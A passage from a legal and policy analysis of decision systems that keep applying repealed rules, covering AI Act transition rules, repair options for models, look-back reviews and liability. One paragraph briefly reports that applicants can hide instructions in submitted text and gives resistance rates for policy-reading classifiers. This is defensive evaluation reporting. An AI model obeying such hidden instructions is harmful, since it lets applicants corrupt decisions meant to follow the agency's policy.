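Her leave came before the ban, but the ban regulates what lenders do, and this lender refused her after it took effect. A transitional rule could change that result. If the legislature had protected only leave that began after January 2023, the refusal would have been lawful.

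Which law applies also depends on the kind of appeal. Some tribunals consider only whether the original decision was lawful when it was made. Others decide the whole case again, and the statute may require them to apply the law in force on the day of the hearing. Such a tribunal can approve an application in March that was correctly refused in September, because the law changed in between.

### When to reopen past decisions

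An organisation that discovers an outdated rule also has to decide what to do about people who never appealed. If the decisions were unlawful when it made them, the case for reopening them is that those people were always entitled to a different result. The organisation may also still hold money it should have paid them.

German benefits law largely adopts this view. Under section 44 of the tenth book of the social code, an agency that wrongly withheld a benefit because it misapplied the law must correct the decision even after the appeal deadline has passed. It generally pays arrears for up to four years, with a shorter limit for basic income support. If the law changes after a correct decision about a continuing benefit, section 48 normally requires the agency to correct the decision only for the future.

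The main argument against reopening old decisions is finality. People need to know at some point that a decision will stand, and courts set deadlines partly because evidence disappears. A lender asked in 2035 to reconsider a refusal from 2024 may no longer have the applicant's bank statements, and the applicant may have bought a home with another loan. Reopening can also hurt people who benefited from the mistake. If an outdated program paid a family too much for three years, a full correction would leave the family with a debt it could not have expected.

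Finality is a weaker argument when the person could not have known that a program was applying a repealed rule. An appeal deadline is fair if people have a real chance to meet it, but a refusal letter that cites the old rule gives them little reason to appeal. The debt problem is fairly simple to solve, because an agency can pay what it owes without reclaiming what it overpaid to people who relied on its decision in good faith.

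Reopening decisions that were lawful when made is harder to justify, because it means choosing to apply a later standard to earlier decisions. Germany did this in 2017 for men convicted under its former ban on sex between men. Parliament annulled the convictions and offered €3,000 for each one, plus €1,500 for each year or part of a year in custody. Opponents of such annulments had argued that parliament should not overturn final court judgments, but until the annulment the men still had convictions for conduct that the state no longer considered wrong.

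The American transplant network likewise changed old waiting times because they still affected who would get the next kidney. If an old decision still affects someone, leaving it alone means applying the old standard today. By correcting only decisions with such continuing effects, the organisation can fix waiting times, criminal records and credit files without reconsidering every decision that later opinion would condemn.

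Reopening past decisions may still be unfair to people who relied on the old standard, such as patients who move down the waiting list when others gain waiting time. An organisation therefore needs a stronger reason to correct a shared list than to pay compensation from its own budget.

When a court gives a statute a new reading, it usually treats the statute as having always meant that. An agency that followed the previously accepted reading in good faith may then find that its past decisions were unlawful when it made them. The EU's Court of Justice limited this retroactive effect in the Test-Achats insurance case by ending the exception that allowed sex-based prices only from a future date.

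### Which existing systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act's main duties cover how organisations build, document and supervise high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and public benefits. These duties were postponed and now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so keeping the original dates would have raised costs too much.

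Article 111 is the Act's transitional rule for systems that already exist. The amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* reproduces, treats them as follows:

| Type of system | On the market or in use before | When its operators must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk system | 2 December 2027 | Only if its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | Only if its design changes significantly |
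| High-risk system intended for public authorities | The same dates | By 2 August 2030 in any case |
| Component of the EU's large border, visa and police databases | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose AI model | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Generator of synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, for the duty to mark its output |

The article refers to "the date of application of Chapter III" without naming a day, and the first two cut-off dates are the most natural reading of that phrase. For general-purpose models, the duties are the separate ones the Act places on their providers.

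A bank and a welfare agency could therefore buy similar scoring systems in 2026 and face different rules. If neither system changes, the agency and its supplier have to comply by August 2030, while the bank and its supplier never have to. The European Commission's page *Recital 177*, which gives the Act's explanation of this rule, justifies treating public authorities more strictly on the grounds that they are accountable to the public.

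The exemption also covers some copies sold after the cut-off date. According to the Omnibus, a provider that lawfully sold or put into service one unit before that date can keep supplying others of the same "type and model" as long as the design stays unchanged. A vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 could still sell an identical one to a new customer in 2033 without a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

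It may be hard to say which copies are identical. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) argues that the Act has no test of its own for when two systems count as the same at a given time. He describes a vendor offering airports two face-recognition systems that use the same underlying models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and has a different interface. Officials call them the same system, while the vendor calls them different so it can charge more for the faster one. Under Article 111, a vendor would instead want to call a new version the same type and model, because that would keep it exempt.

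The Omnibus postponement permanently affects existing systems, although Verfassungsblog (2026) remarked that it only gave Brussels more time. The original Article 111 exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed that cut-off by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by two years for embedded ones. A hiring program first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old text, but may now never have to.

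### The incentive to leave an old system alone

Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a private company keeps its exemption only while it avoids significant design changes. Suppose a vendor sells a hiring model in 2026 that marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and in 2029 this becomes legally risky. Changing the model would cost €20,000, and the vendor expects to pay €60,000 in claims if it does nothing. If the vendor had to comply with the Act anyway, it would make the change. Under Article 111, however, the change could end the exemption, and full compliance with the high-risk rules would add €150,000, for a total of €170,000. It would then be cheaper to leave the model alone and pay the claims.

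These figures are invented, and the high-risk duties have not started, so nobody can yet measure how companies respond. The size of the incentive also depends on which repairs count as significant. Recital 177 equates a significant change with the Act's "substantial modification", which the Act defines by comparison with an initial conformity assessment. An exempt system never had that assessment under the Act, so there is no assessed starting point for the comparison. CERRE points out the same problem for general-purpose systems.

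Existing EU product guidance suggests that small repairs may not count as substantial changes. As CERRE summarises it, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Removing an outdated criterion might do none of these things. But the AI Act's definition depends on whether a change affects compliance, and CERRE reads it as neutral about whether the effect is good or bad, which suggests that an improvement could count too.

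Adding human judgment may be risky for the same reason. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), a change that affects compliance with the rules on transparency or human oversight can be substantial if nobody planned it in the original assessment. A company that adds a step where staff weigh each person's circumstances, as the Australian law required, might therefore lose its exemption even if the change makes its system fairer. When CERRE published its paper in June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on substantial modification. Those guidelines could reduce the problem by excluding narrow corrections required by a new law.

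Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls the provision "a loophole", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act beyond high-level overviews* criticizes the Act for setting no later date after which these systems must leave the market if they do not comply, although EU product-safety laws usually set one for old products. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, warned that postponing the high-risk duties would leave more systems outside them, according to Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus*. They accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were at least partly objective.

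The Act justifies the exemption on the grounds that operators need legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of service. ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’* reports that companies welcomed the new dates partly because they ended uncertainty. A vendor that trained a model in 2019 may no longer have the data or records needed to show compliance, so a strict deadline could force customers to abandon a system that works well. Even if the records survive, the vendor would have to pay for a full assessment. Existing product guidance lets a company reuse earlier tests for parts that a change does not affect, but a system that has never been assessed may have few tests to reuse.

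These are good reasons for a long adaptation period, but weaker reasons for an exemption with no end. In *Landgraf*, the Court objected to new liability for things people had already done. A duty to bring an old hiring model into compliance by 2030 would regulate only its future use, and the Act already imposes that deadline on systems intended for public authorities. The exemption will probably end soon for products that vendors update often, but it will last longest for systems that nobody changes, which are also the most likely to contain an outdated rule.

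### Laws that still apply to an exempt system

Article 111 removes only some duties under the AI Act, and none under other laws. Operators covered by the article are exempt from the Act's high-risk duties, including the duty to monitor a system after sale. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as building systems to exploit people's vulnerabilities, still apply to old systems.

Other laws still apply to an exempt system. By its own terms, the Act does not affect the EU's data protection regulation, apart from two narrow provisions on the use of personal data. A person rejected by a bank's fully automated decision can therefore still invoke that regulation's right to human intervention, no matter when the bank bought its system. An employer that uses an exempt hiring model must still obey discrimination law, and Article 111 gives it no defence if a rejected applicant proves unlawful discrimination.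 An agency must still pay the benefits that current law provides.

However, the exemption may make that proof harder to find. The amended Article 77, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets bodies that enforce equality law get documents that companies keep because of the AI Act. The provider of an exempt system may never have had to produce those documents. The equality body can still question the company under any powers it has from other laws, but it may then have to reconstruct how the system works.

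### Rules that apply to old systems in California and New York

In two American jurisdictions, the duties apply to using a system, so its age matters much less. In September 2025, California's privacy agency finalised rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs. Businesses already using such technology were given until 1 January 2027 to comply, and they cannot avoid the rules by leaving their software unchanged. They must tell people about the technology and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The rules cover only businesses large enough to fall under the state's privacy law, and only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions.

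New York City has enforced a similar principle in hiring since July 2023. An employer may not use a covered automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. A tool built in 2015 needs a new audit every year, even if it hasn't changed. The audit mainly compares how often applicants of each sex, race and ethnicity succeed, so it could reveal that deducting points for career gaps disadvantages women. It would probably miss an outdated rule that affected all these groups equally.

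Both approaches remove the reward for leaving a system unchanged, but they require less of each operator than the AI Act does. A notice or a yearly comparison of success rates costs far less than documenting an old model's training. Europe could give every exempt system a final compliance date, as it has for public authorities, and require simpler checks on the system's decisions until then.

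## How can an outdated system be corrected?

When an audit or a complaint reveals that a system is out of date, someone has to choose a repair, and the cheapest one may create more wrong decisions than it removes. Suppose the invented system's 10,000 cases, 150 of which a new law reverses, are applications for a housing grant. A model trained on past decisions scores each applicant and approves those with at least 60 points.

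The old law excluded students, so the model learned to refuse them. The new law admits students who support a child, if they meet the other conditions. Two hundred students who support a child apply, and the model refuses them all, although 150 meet the other conditions.

### Changing a rule, an input or a threshold

If the grant system ran on coded rules, a programmer could change "refuse students" to "refuse students without children", and all 150 would get the right answer. This works only if the database records whether applicants have children. The program must also keep the old rule for any claims that the old law still governs. The repair can fail if the programmer misreads the law or misses a second copy of the rule, such as one in the program that calculates payments.

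A trained model has no such line to edit. Engineers could delete the student field and retrain, which would make sense if the law forbade considering student status at all. But the law still excludes students without children. Suppose 900 of them apply and 600 meet every other condition. Even if the deletion worked perfectly, the model would correctly approve the 150 and wrongly approve the 600.

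Deletion can also fail because other inputs stand in for the missing one. Suppose the lender that deducted 15 points for a long employment gap drops this input and refits its formula to the same repayment records. In those records, 80% of borrowers with a break in pension contributions had a long gap, compared with 5% of other borrowers. If pension breaks had no weight before, and neither fact is related to the other inputs, the refitted formula gives

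average deduction with a pension break = 15 × 0.80 = 12 points

average deduction without one = 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 points

The woman who had 68 points before deductions now gets 56, and the lender still refuses her. If it had removed only the 15-point deduction, she would have passed, but the scores might no longer match how often borrowers repay. Engineers can look for stand-ins for the deleted fact by trying to predict it from the remaining inputs. For this test, the lender has to keep a record of the fact, even though it may no longer count it in decisions.

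Moving the threshold is quicker, since it changes only one number, but it affects everyone who scores near it. Suppose 60 of the 150 students score between 50 and 59, along with 700 applicants whom the law still excludes. Lowering the threshold to 50 would correct 60 decisions but introduce 700 new mistakes. Moving the threshold is the right repair when the norm that changed was itself a threshold, such as how much risk justifies detaining someone.

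### Relabelling old cases and retraining

When a new law takes effect, nobody has decided a case under it, so engineers have no new decisions to train on. Waiting for new decisions may not help, because if the outdated model keeps making them, the new records will follow the old rule.

Staff can relabel old cases with the decision the new law would require. Suppose the training data contain 50,000 cases, including 1,000 students with children. At half an hour each, relabelling those 1,000 cases takes 500 hours. Some may be impossible to relabel, because an official who refused a student on the first page of the form had no reason to ask about income. After retraining, engineers have to check that the model hasn't started treating other applicants differently.

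Prior and colleagues describe two methods for keeping legal models up to date through continual training. ChronosLex trains a model on legal texts in date order. LexTempus leaves the main model unchanged and adds small trainable modules when the statistics of incoming text shift, which helps the model retain older law. Both methods adapt a model only after the new law has appeared in its training data.

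### Editing a language model

If the agency uses a language model, engineers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. They can also use model editing, which alters selected weights to replace a single fact. Editing avoids full retraining, but the model's other answers may not reflect what follows from the changed fact.

The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether editing one fact in a language model also updates the facts that follow from it. Suppose an edit adds the fact that Tom is Anna's brother. The model should then also identify Anna as Tom's sister. If it can give Tom's workplace, it should give the same workplace for Anna's brother. If it can identify Anna as Ben's wife, it should name Tom as the brother of Ben's wife.

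*SUIT* (2025) tested three editing methods, including its own, on 100 single edits about well-known subjects. The table shows how often the edited models answered correctly.

| What the question tests | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct logical consequence (Tom's sister) | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| A further fact about the new answer (Tom's workplace) | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
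| The edited fact reached through someone else (Ben's wife) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other facts about Anna that should stay the same | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

Even these scores may be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 31.9% of the benchmark's questions about consequences in its test set, the answer appeared word for word in the edit, so a model could copy it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that write by filling in masked words. They scored 33% and 50% on logical consequences, but those figures are based on only nine and eight edits, respectively.

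None of these tests involves statutes, so they don't give a failure rate for law. But they suggest that a model edited to say that students with children can get the grant might still refuse an applicant whose file says "enrolled at university, one daughter". According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), the original RippleEdits study found that giving a model the new fact in its prompt worked better than changing its weights.

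### Giving the model the policy when it decides

Operators can now change the rules that some classifiers apply by editing a document. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss-safeguard, which sort online content by a written policy. The models receive the policy together with the content, then return a decision and their reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy behind the labels, so a new policy means retraining.

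OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI tool.

That scoring is strict, since a model that judged five policies independently with 86% accuracy on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so its figures cannot be converted into accuracy on a single policy. The figures also come from fixed policies, so they don't show whether the models change the right answers when someone amends a clause.

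OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reads a written policy. Reading the policy for every item is also slow and expensive. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing power. The model's written reasoning can refer to rules that are not in the policy, so an auditor cannot rely on it to explain the decision.

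People can also hide instructions in the text they submit. When OpenAI tested this in a chat setting, the smaller model resisted such instructions 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was built from. OpenAI doesn't recommend the models for chat, but an agency that accepts free text from applicants should test for the same problem.

*AdaGuard* (2026), a similar model for checking the behaviour of AI agents, places the policy in a trusted part of the input and the material under review in a separate, untrusted part. Its mid-sized version got 89.3% of decisions right on one benchmark and 71.8% on another, so a good score on one set of policies does not guarantee a good score on an agency's own.

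Suppose a policy-reading model decides grant applications with 90% accuracy. If it replaces the old model entirely, it decides correctly for 135 of the 150 students but makes 985 mistakes among the other 9,850 applicants, compared with the old model's 500. The agency would do better to use it only for the 200 students with children.

### Checking the output or switching the system off

A rule check after the model can pick out those 200 refusals without changing the model itself. The check is a short program that holds a refusal before it goes out if the applicant is a student with a child. If the program approves these applicants automatically, it corrects 150 decisions and makes 50 new mistakes. If it sends them to officials, reviewing them at half an hour each takes about 100 hours for every 10,000 applications.

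The check fails if the recorded data cannot identify the affected group. After several amendments, the agency may also have many checks that conflict with one another.

Switching the system off stops its mistakes immediately, even if nobody yet understands them. But officials would need 5,000 hours to decide all 10,000 applications by hand, and some applicants could wait months for their money. Suspending a penalty is easier, because people keep their income in the meantime. The pause must also cover every process that could have the same effect. Australia's pause at first missed cancellations under another section of the Act. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended resuming the paused cancellations only once the department had corrected the errors and had processes to keep future cancellations lawful.

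The next table compares the repairs for the grant system, assuming that officials make no mistakes and that the retrained and policy-reading models are 90% accurate on the affected group.

| Repair | Correct decisions among the 150 | New mistakes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the rule, if it is coded | 150 | 0 | Programming and tests |
| Delete the student field | Up to 150 | Up to 600 | Retraining |
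| Lower the threshold to 50 | 60 | 700 | Almost none |
| Relabel old cases and retrain | 135 | 5 | 500 hours, plus retraining |
| Policy-reading model for everyone | 135 | 485 more than before | Computing |
| Policy-reading model for the 200 | 135 | 5 | Less computing |
| Send the 200 to officials | 150 | 0 | 100 hours |
| Switch the system off | 150 | 0 | 5,000 hours |

For this trained model, the best first step is to send the 200 affected people's cases to officials for manual review. Their decisions would also give engineers correctly labelled cases for retraining. If 5,000 people were affected, manual review would take 2,500 hours, which would make retraining much more attractive. Editing is not in the table because the published tests provide no basis for estimating its performance.

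### Approving a repair in advance

In regulated fields, a repair may also need official approval. The FDA lets medical device manufacturers ask for approval of later changes when they first submit a device. They do this through a predetermined change control plan, for which Congress created a legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to devices that use AI and recommends that a plan contain three parts:

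- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that checks photographs of skin for signs of cancer, and plans to retrain it on images from newer cameras. The protocol sets out which images the company will use, how it will retrain the model, and what score the new version must reach. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission. The December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance covers both updates made by people and those the software makes automatically.

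Some useful changes fall outside what a predetermined change control plan allows. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* reports that, under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for devices in general, a plan should contain only "a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can test. The changes should generally not alter the device's intended use. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes narrow exceptions, such as naming a subgroup of patients within a population the device already covers.

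The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) set out similar limits in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (August 2026). Under these principles, a manufacturer should have a way to stop any change that fails the criteria set in advance. Revising a change control plan will itself usually require new approval.

The rules for medical devices that use generative AI are less settled. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA notes that these devices can change through their prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails as well as their underlying model, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). A hospital product that reads a written policy might therefore count as changed when someone edits the policy. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such devices go on sale and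 rely more on monitoring afterwards.

### Can a plan cover a changed norm?

These plans suit improvements in performance, because the manufacturer and the regulator can agree beforehand on what counts as better. A change in norms alters that standard. If doctors decide that software should no longer consider a certain fact, a test based on the old standard may reject the corrected version.

Refitting the kidney equation without race made it less accurate for patients who were not Black. IMDRF expects changed software to keep meeting the performance requirements of the version regulators approved. If the equation had been a device whose plan for changes forbade any loss of accuracy for any group, that plan would have blocked the refit.

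A plan could more easily cover a norm change that someone else will publish in a precise form. For example, a manufacturer could promise to adopt each new edition of a named reference equation within 60 days and test that the software reproduces it exactly. It is unclear whether the FDA would approve such a plan, because nobody would know yet what the next edition contained.

For less predictable changes, a plan could still specify the procedure, such as how and how quickly experts will relabel the test cases. The regulator would then have to review the new standard but not the whole testing method. This would save time without requiring the regulator to approve a standard before anyone has seen it.

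### A test suite derived from the statute

Any operator can prepare for amendments by linking each provision of the law to the code that applies it and to test cases with known answers. For the grant, part of this record might look like this:

| Provision | Code | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Students qualify only if they support a child | Student check | Student without a child: refuse. Same student with a child: approve. Same student with a child, claiming for a month before the new law: refuse. |
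| The agency may waive a debt in cases of hardship | Debt collection | Debtor reports hardship: stop and pass the case to an official. |

The second provision gives officials discretion, so the test checks that the program hands the case to an official. The right final decision depends on the person's circumstances, so no test can specify it without them.

When the legislature amends a provision, every test linked to it is no longer valid. A lawyer writes the new correct answers, and staff run the new tests on the old program before anyone changes it, expecting at least one to fail. If they all pass, either the amendment changed nothing in practice or the lawyer has missed what it changed. After staff update the program, they rerun the whole suite, since a change to one rule can break another.

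In Australia, the test for section 42AF(2) would have expired when the section's "must" became "may". Someone would then have had to write a new test specifying what the program should do when an officer had a choice. This might have exposed the mistake, but the department believed the amendment only confirmed existing practice, so the new test could have repeated the error.

In a trained model, no particular piece of code corresponds to a legal provision, but test cases can still show whether the model is outdated. Testing the grant model on ten invented students with children who meet all the other conditions would show on the first day of the new law that it is outdated.

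Language models could help draft such tests. Prior and colleagues used one to compare successive versions of German provisions, set aside purely editorial changes, and write cases whose answer depended on the amendment. Experts validated the questions the researchers used, and an agency's lawyers would have to check each test too. The method also needs dated copies of the law. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past consolidated statutes, so the researchers had to use a privately run website. Someone has to add tests by hand when a court reinterprets a provision.

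### The steps of a look-back review

Correcting the system does nothing for people it has already refused. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that the Australian agencies prepare a plan for measuring the scale of errors and repairing them promptly, with options for correcting many cases at once. Suppose the grant agency handles 10,000 applications a month and discovers its mistake after six months. It could proceed as follows:

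1. Stop the outdated decisions and save the old version of the system, its inputs and its outputs. Without them, staff may be unable to work out later why the system refused someone.
2. Establish which decisions the new law governs. The period may begin on the day the law took effect, or a transitional rule may set another date.
3. Search for everyone the change could affect, whether or not they complained. Here the search finds 1,200 refused students with children among 60,000 decisions. If the database did not record children, the agency would have to contact all the students it had refused.
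4. Decide those cases again under the right law. This takes about 600 hours, compared with 30,000 for every file, and should find about 900 people who qualify. Where the law gives discretion, an official has to consider each person's circumstances, and may need to ask for information that the old form never requested.
5. Pay people without making them apply, if the records are good enough. The agency should tell each person which decision was wrong, when it was made and how to claim for other losses, such as late fees on rent.
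6. Correct any records that relied on the refusals. Another office may have used a refusal to reject an application for a different benefit.
7. Check a random sample of the decisions that the search left out. If staff read 300 of the remaining 58,800 files and find nobody affected by the change, they can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 1% (3 ÷ 300). That could still mean almost 588 people. Reading 3,000 files with the same result would lower the limit to about 59.

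## Who is responsible for reviewing the decisions?

The grant agency could not begin its look-back review until someone noticed that the law had changed, which took six months. Noticing the change is the first of five tasks. Someone also has to find the systems the change affects, stop or correct them, re-examine past decisions, and compensate the people who lost out. The person or organization best placed to do one task often cannot do the next.

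### Who can do each task

Suppose the agency bought its scoring model from a vendor, which makes the vendor the provider and the agency the deployer. The agency's lawyers will probably hear about the amendment first, because a vendor with customers in fifteen countries has far more law to keep track of and less reason to read each change closely. A caseworker who has read the circular may spot a refusal that contradicts it. The refused student knows that she has a child, but probably doesn't know that this now matters. A court can settle what the new provision means, but only after someone sues.

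To find the affected systems, someone must know both what the law now requires and what each program does. In Australia, two agencies each had part of this knowledge but did not combine it. Stopping a system is easier, since the agency can do it the same day. But usually only the vendor can retrain the model, and a caseworker can override a refusal only if the software allows it.

| Task | Who usually knows enough | Who has the power | Legal duty in late 2026 |
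|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the change | Deployer's lawyers, front-line staff | Deployer | Seldom explicit |
| Find affected systems | Deployer and provider together | Deployer | US hospitals must look for tools that use race, sex and certain other facts |
| Stop or correct them | Provider for the model, deployer for its use | Both; regulators and courts can order it | Deployer must decide lawfully; the AI Act's duties come later |
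| Re-examine past decisions | Deployer, which has the files | Deployer, regulator or court | Depends on the field and country |
| Compensate people | Affected people know their losses | Deployer, provider or court | Depends on the type of loss |

The agency's duty to apply current law makes it answerable for wrong decisions once they are discovered, but does not require anyone to look for them. Regulators sometimes require a search after a single change, as the US transplant network did when it made every programme search its waiting list. General duties to keep looking are rarer, and the existing ones cover only part of the problem.

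### What the AI Act will require

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it for as long as it is in use. Under the amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 72*, the provider must collect data to evaluate whether the system still complies with Chapter III, Section 2. That section covers risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among other matters, but does not mention the law on housing grants.

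A vendor could therefore monitor the grant model carefully and report that its documentation is complete and its accuracy unchanged, while the model refuses every student with a child. The monitoring duty can also be read more broadly, because the law firm CMS describes the purpose of monitoring as identifying any need for corrective or preventive action, and the Act's risk management rules cover risks to fundamental rights. A provider that learned of unlawful refusals might have to treat them as such a risk. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, which could settle how far providers have to follow changes in other laws.

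Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think a system does not conform to the AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and deployers. Again, the duty depends on a breach of the Act, so it may not apply to a model that breaks only a national benefits statute.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to monitor the system as its instructions describe. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. A wrongly refused housing grant could count as such a risk, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a right to housing assistance. It is less clear that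 a bank would have to suspend a system that calculates late fees under a repealed rule.

Deployers must also tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case. The student would learn that the agency used a model, but not that the model applied last year's law.

Deployers have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. The Australian cancellations went on for almost 27 months, so by the end, an agency that kept its logs for only six months would have lost those from about the first 21. An agency that might have to re-examine its decisions should keep the logs for at least as long as people can challenge those decisions.

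Articles 20 and 26 start to apply with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028. Article 72 is in a different chapter, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a reproduction of the amended timetable, does not list among the postponed ones. Article 72 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little effect yet because the provisions that define high-risk systems and set their requirements do not apply yet. None of the three articles will apply to systems that stay exempt under Article 111.

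### American hospitals and banks

The rule that comes closest to requiring a review is a US health regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, which applies to hospitals, insurers and other organisations that receive federal health funding. According to the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), each organisation has "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability to support decisions about patients. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination.

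The rule applies whether or not a tool counts as AI. Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software. A hospital that still used the 2009 kidney equation would have to identify it, because race is one of the inputs. The duty is continuous, so a hospital that checked its tools in 2025 must keep checking them.

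But the search covers only six kinds of input, so it can miss outdated norms. If doctors lower the blood pressure at which they start treatment, a program that keeps the old threshold might not use any of the six. A tool can also use a stand-in for one of them, such as a postcode that closely tracks race. The regulation's general ban on discrimination still covers that tool, but the specific duty to look for such tools does not clearly cover it.

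A federal court struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule on 22 October 2025. HHS (2026), the US health department, said these parts concerned gender identity and told organisations that the rule's core protections remained in effect. It also confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that it will not enforce the provisions the court removed. The duty to check tools that use race or age therefore appears to stand, but its practical effect depends on how actively the department enforces it.

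American bank guidance has moved the other way. Supervisors' 2011 guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses or bad decisions from faulty or misused models, recommended that banks review each model at least once a year. The three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new version still discusses validation, monitoring and vendor products, but it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

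The new guidance also leaves out several of the systems most likely to matter here. It covers the lender's fitted formula, which deducts 15 points for an employment gap, but not a coded rule with no statistical or economic theory behind it, like the one in the Australian benefits computer. The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, but they plan to ask for comments on how banks use them.

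A bank could follow the guidance closely and still miss a changed norm, because one of the recommended checks, comparing a model's predictions with later repayments, does not show whether a refusal was lawful. The bank must still obey lending law, but someone has to notice that the new law applies to the old deduction.

### When the provider has to pay for harm

A new European Union law on defective products could give providers a financial reason to keep some systems up to date. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online, and AI providers as manufacturers. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but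 not that the manufacturer was careless.

Suppose that in January 2027 a company starts selling a program that calculates drug doses. In 2029 a trial shows that the usual dose harms patients with weak kidneys, and doctors lower it. The company can send hospitals an update with the lower dose but does not. In 2030 a patient receives the old dose and suffers permanent injury.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect is a lack of software updates "necessary to maintain safety" and supplying them was within the manufacturer's control. The company had that control because it could send updates. Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available. This will not help the company either, because knowledge that becomes available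 while the company still controls the product counts, and by 2030 the trial had been public for a year.

The patient could still lose. She has to show that the old dose was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. The European Union explains the rule on missing updates mainly in terms of cybersecurity, so the company could argue that the rule does not apply to medical standards, although the wording of Article 11 has no such limit. The company would also have a good defence if it had sent the update and the hospital had not installed it.

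The Directive does help claimants with evidence. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

None of this helps the student whose application the grant model refused, because the Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability, so an applicant who loses €3,000 because a program applied a repealed rule has no claim under the Directive. Most outdated decisions in welfare, lending and hiring cause this kind of loss.

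Claims under the Directive also generally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A patient who receives the old dose in 2038 could not use the Directive against a company whose program went on sale in 2027 and had not changed substantially since. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, so companies that leave their software unchanged stop being liable soonest.

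Member states also have to write the Directive into national law, and many were late. By late summer, three countries had finished and twelve had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), and its courts will be able to order suppliers and regulators, as well as the defendant, to disclose evidence. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had published no draft by 4 December. Until a country passes its law, people there generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company.

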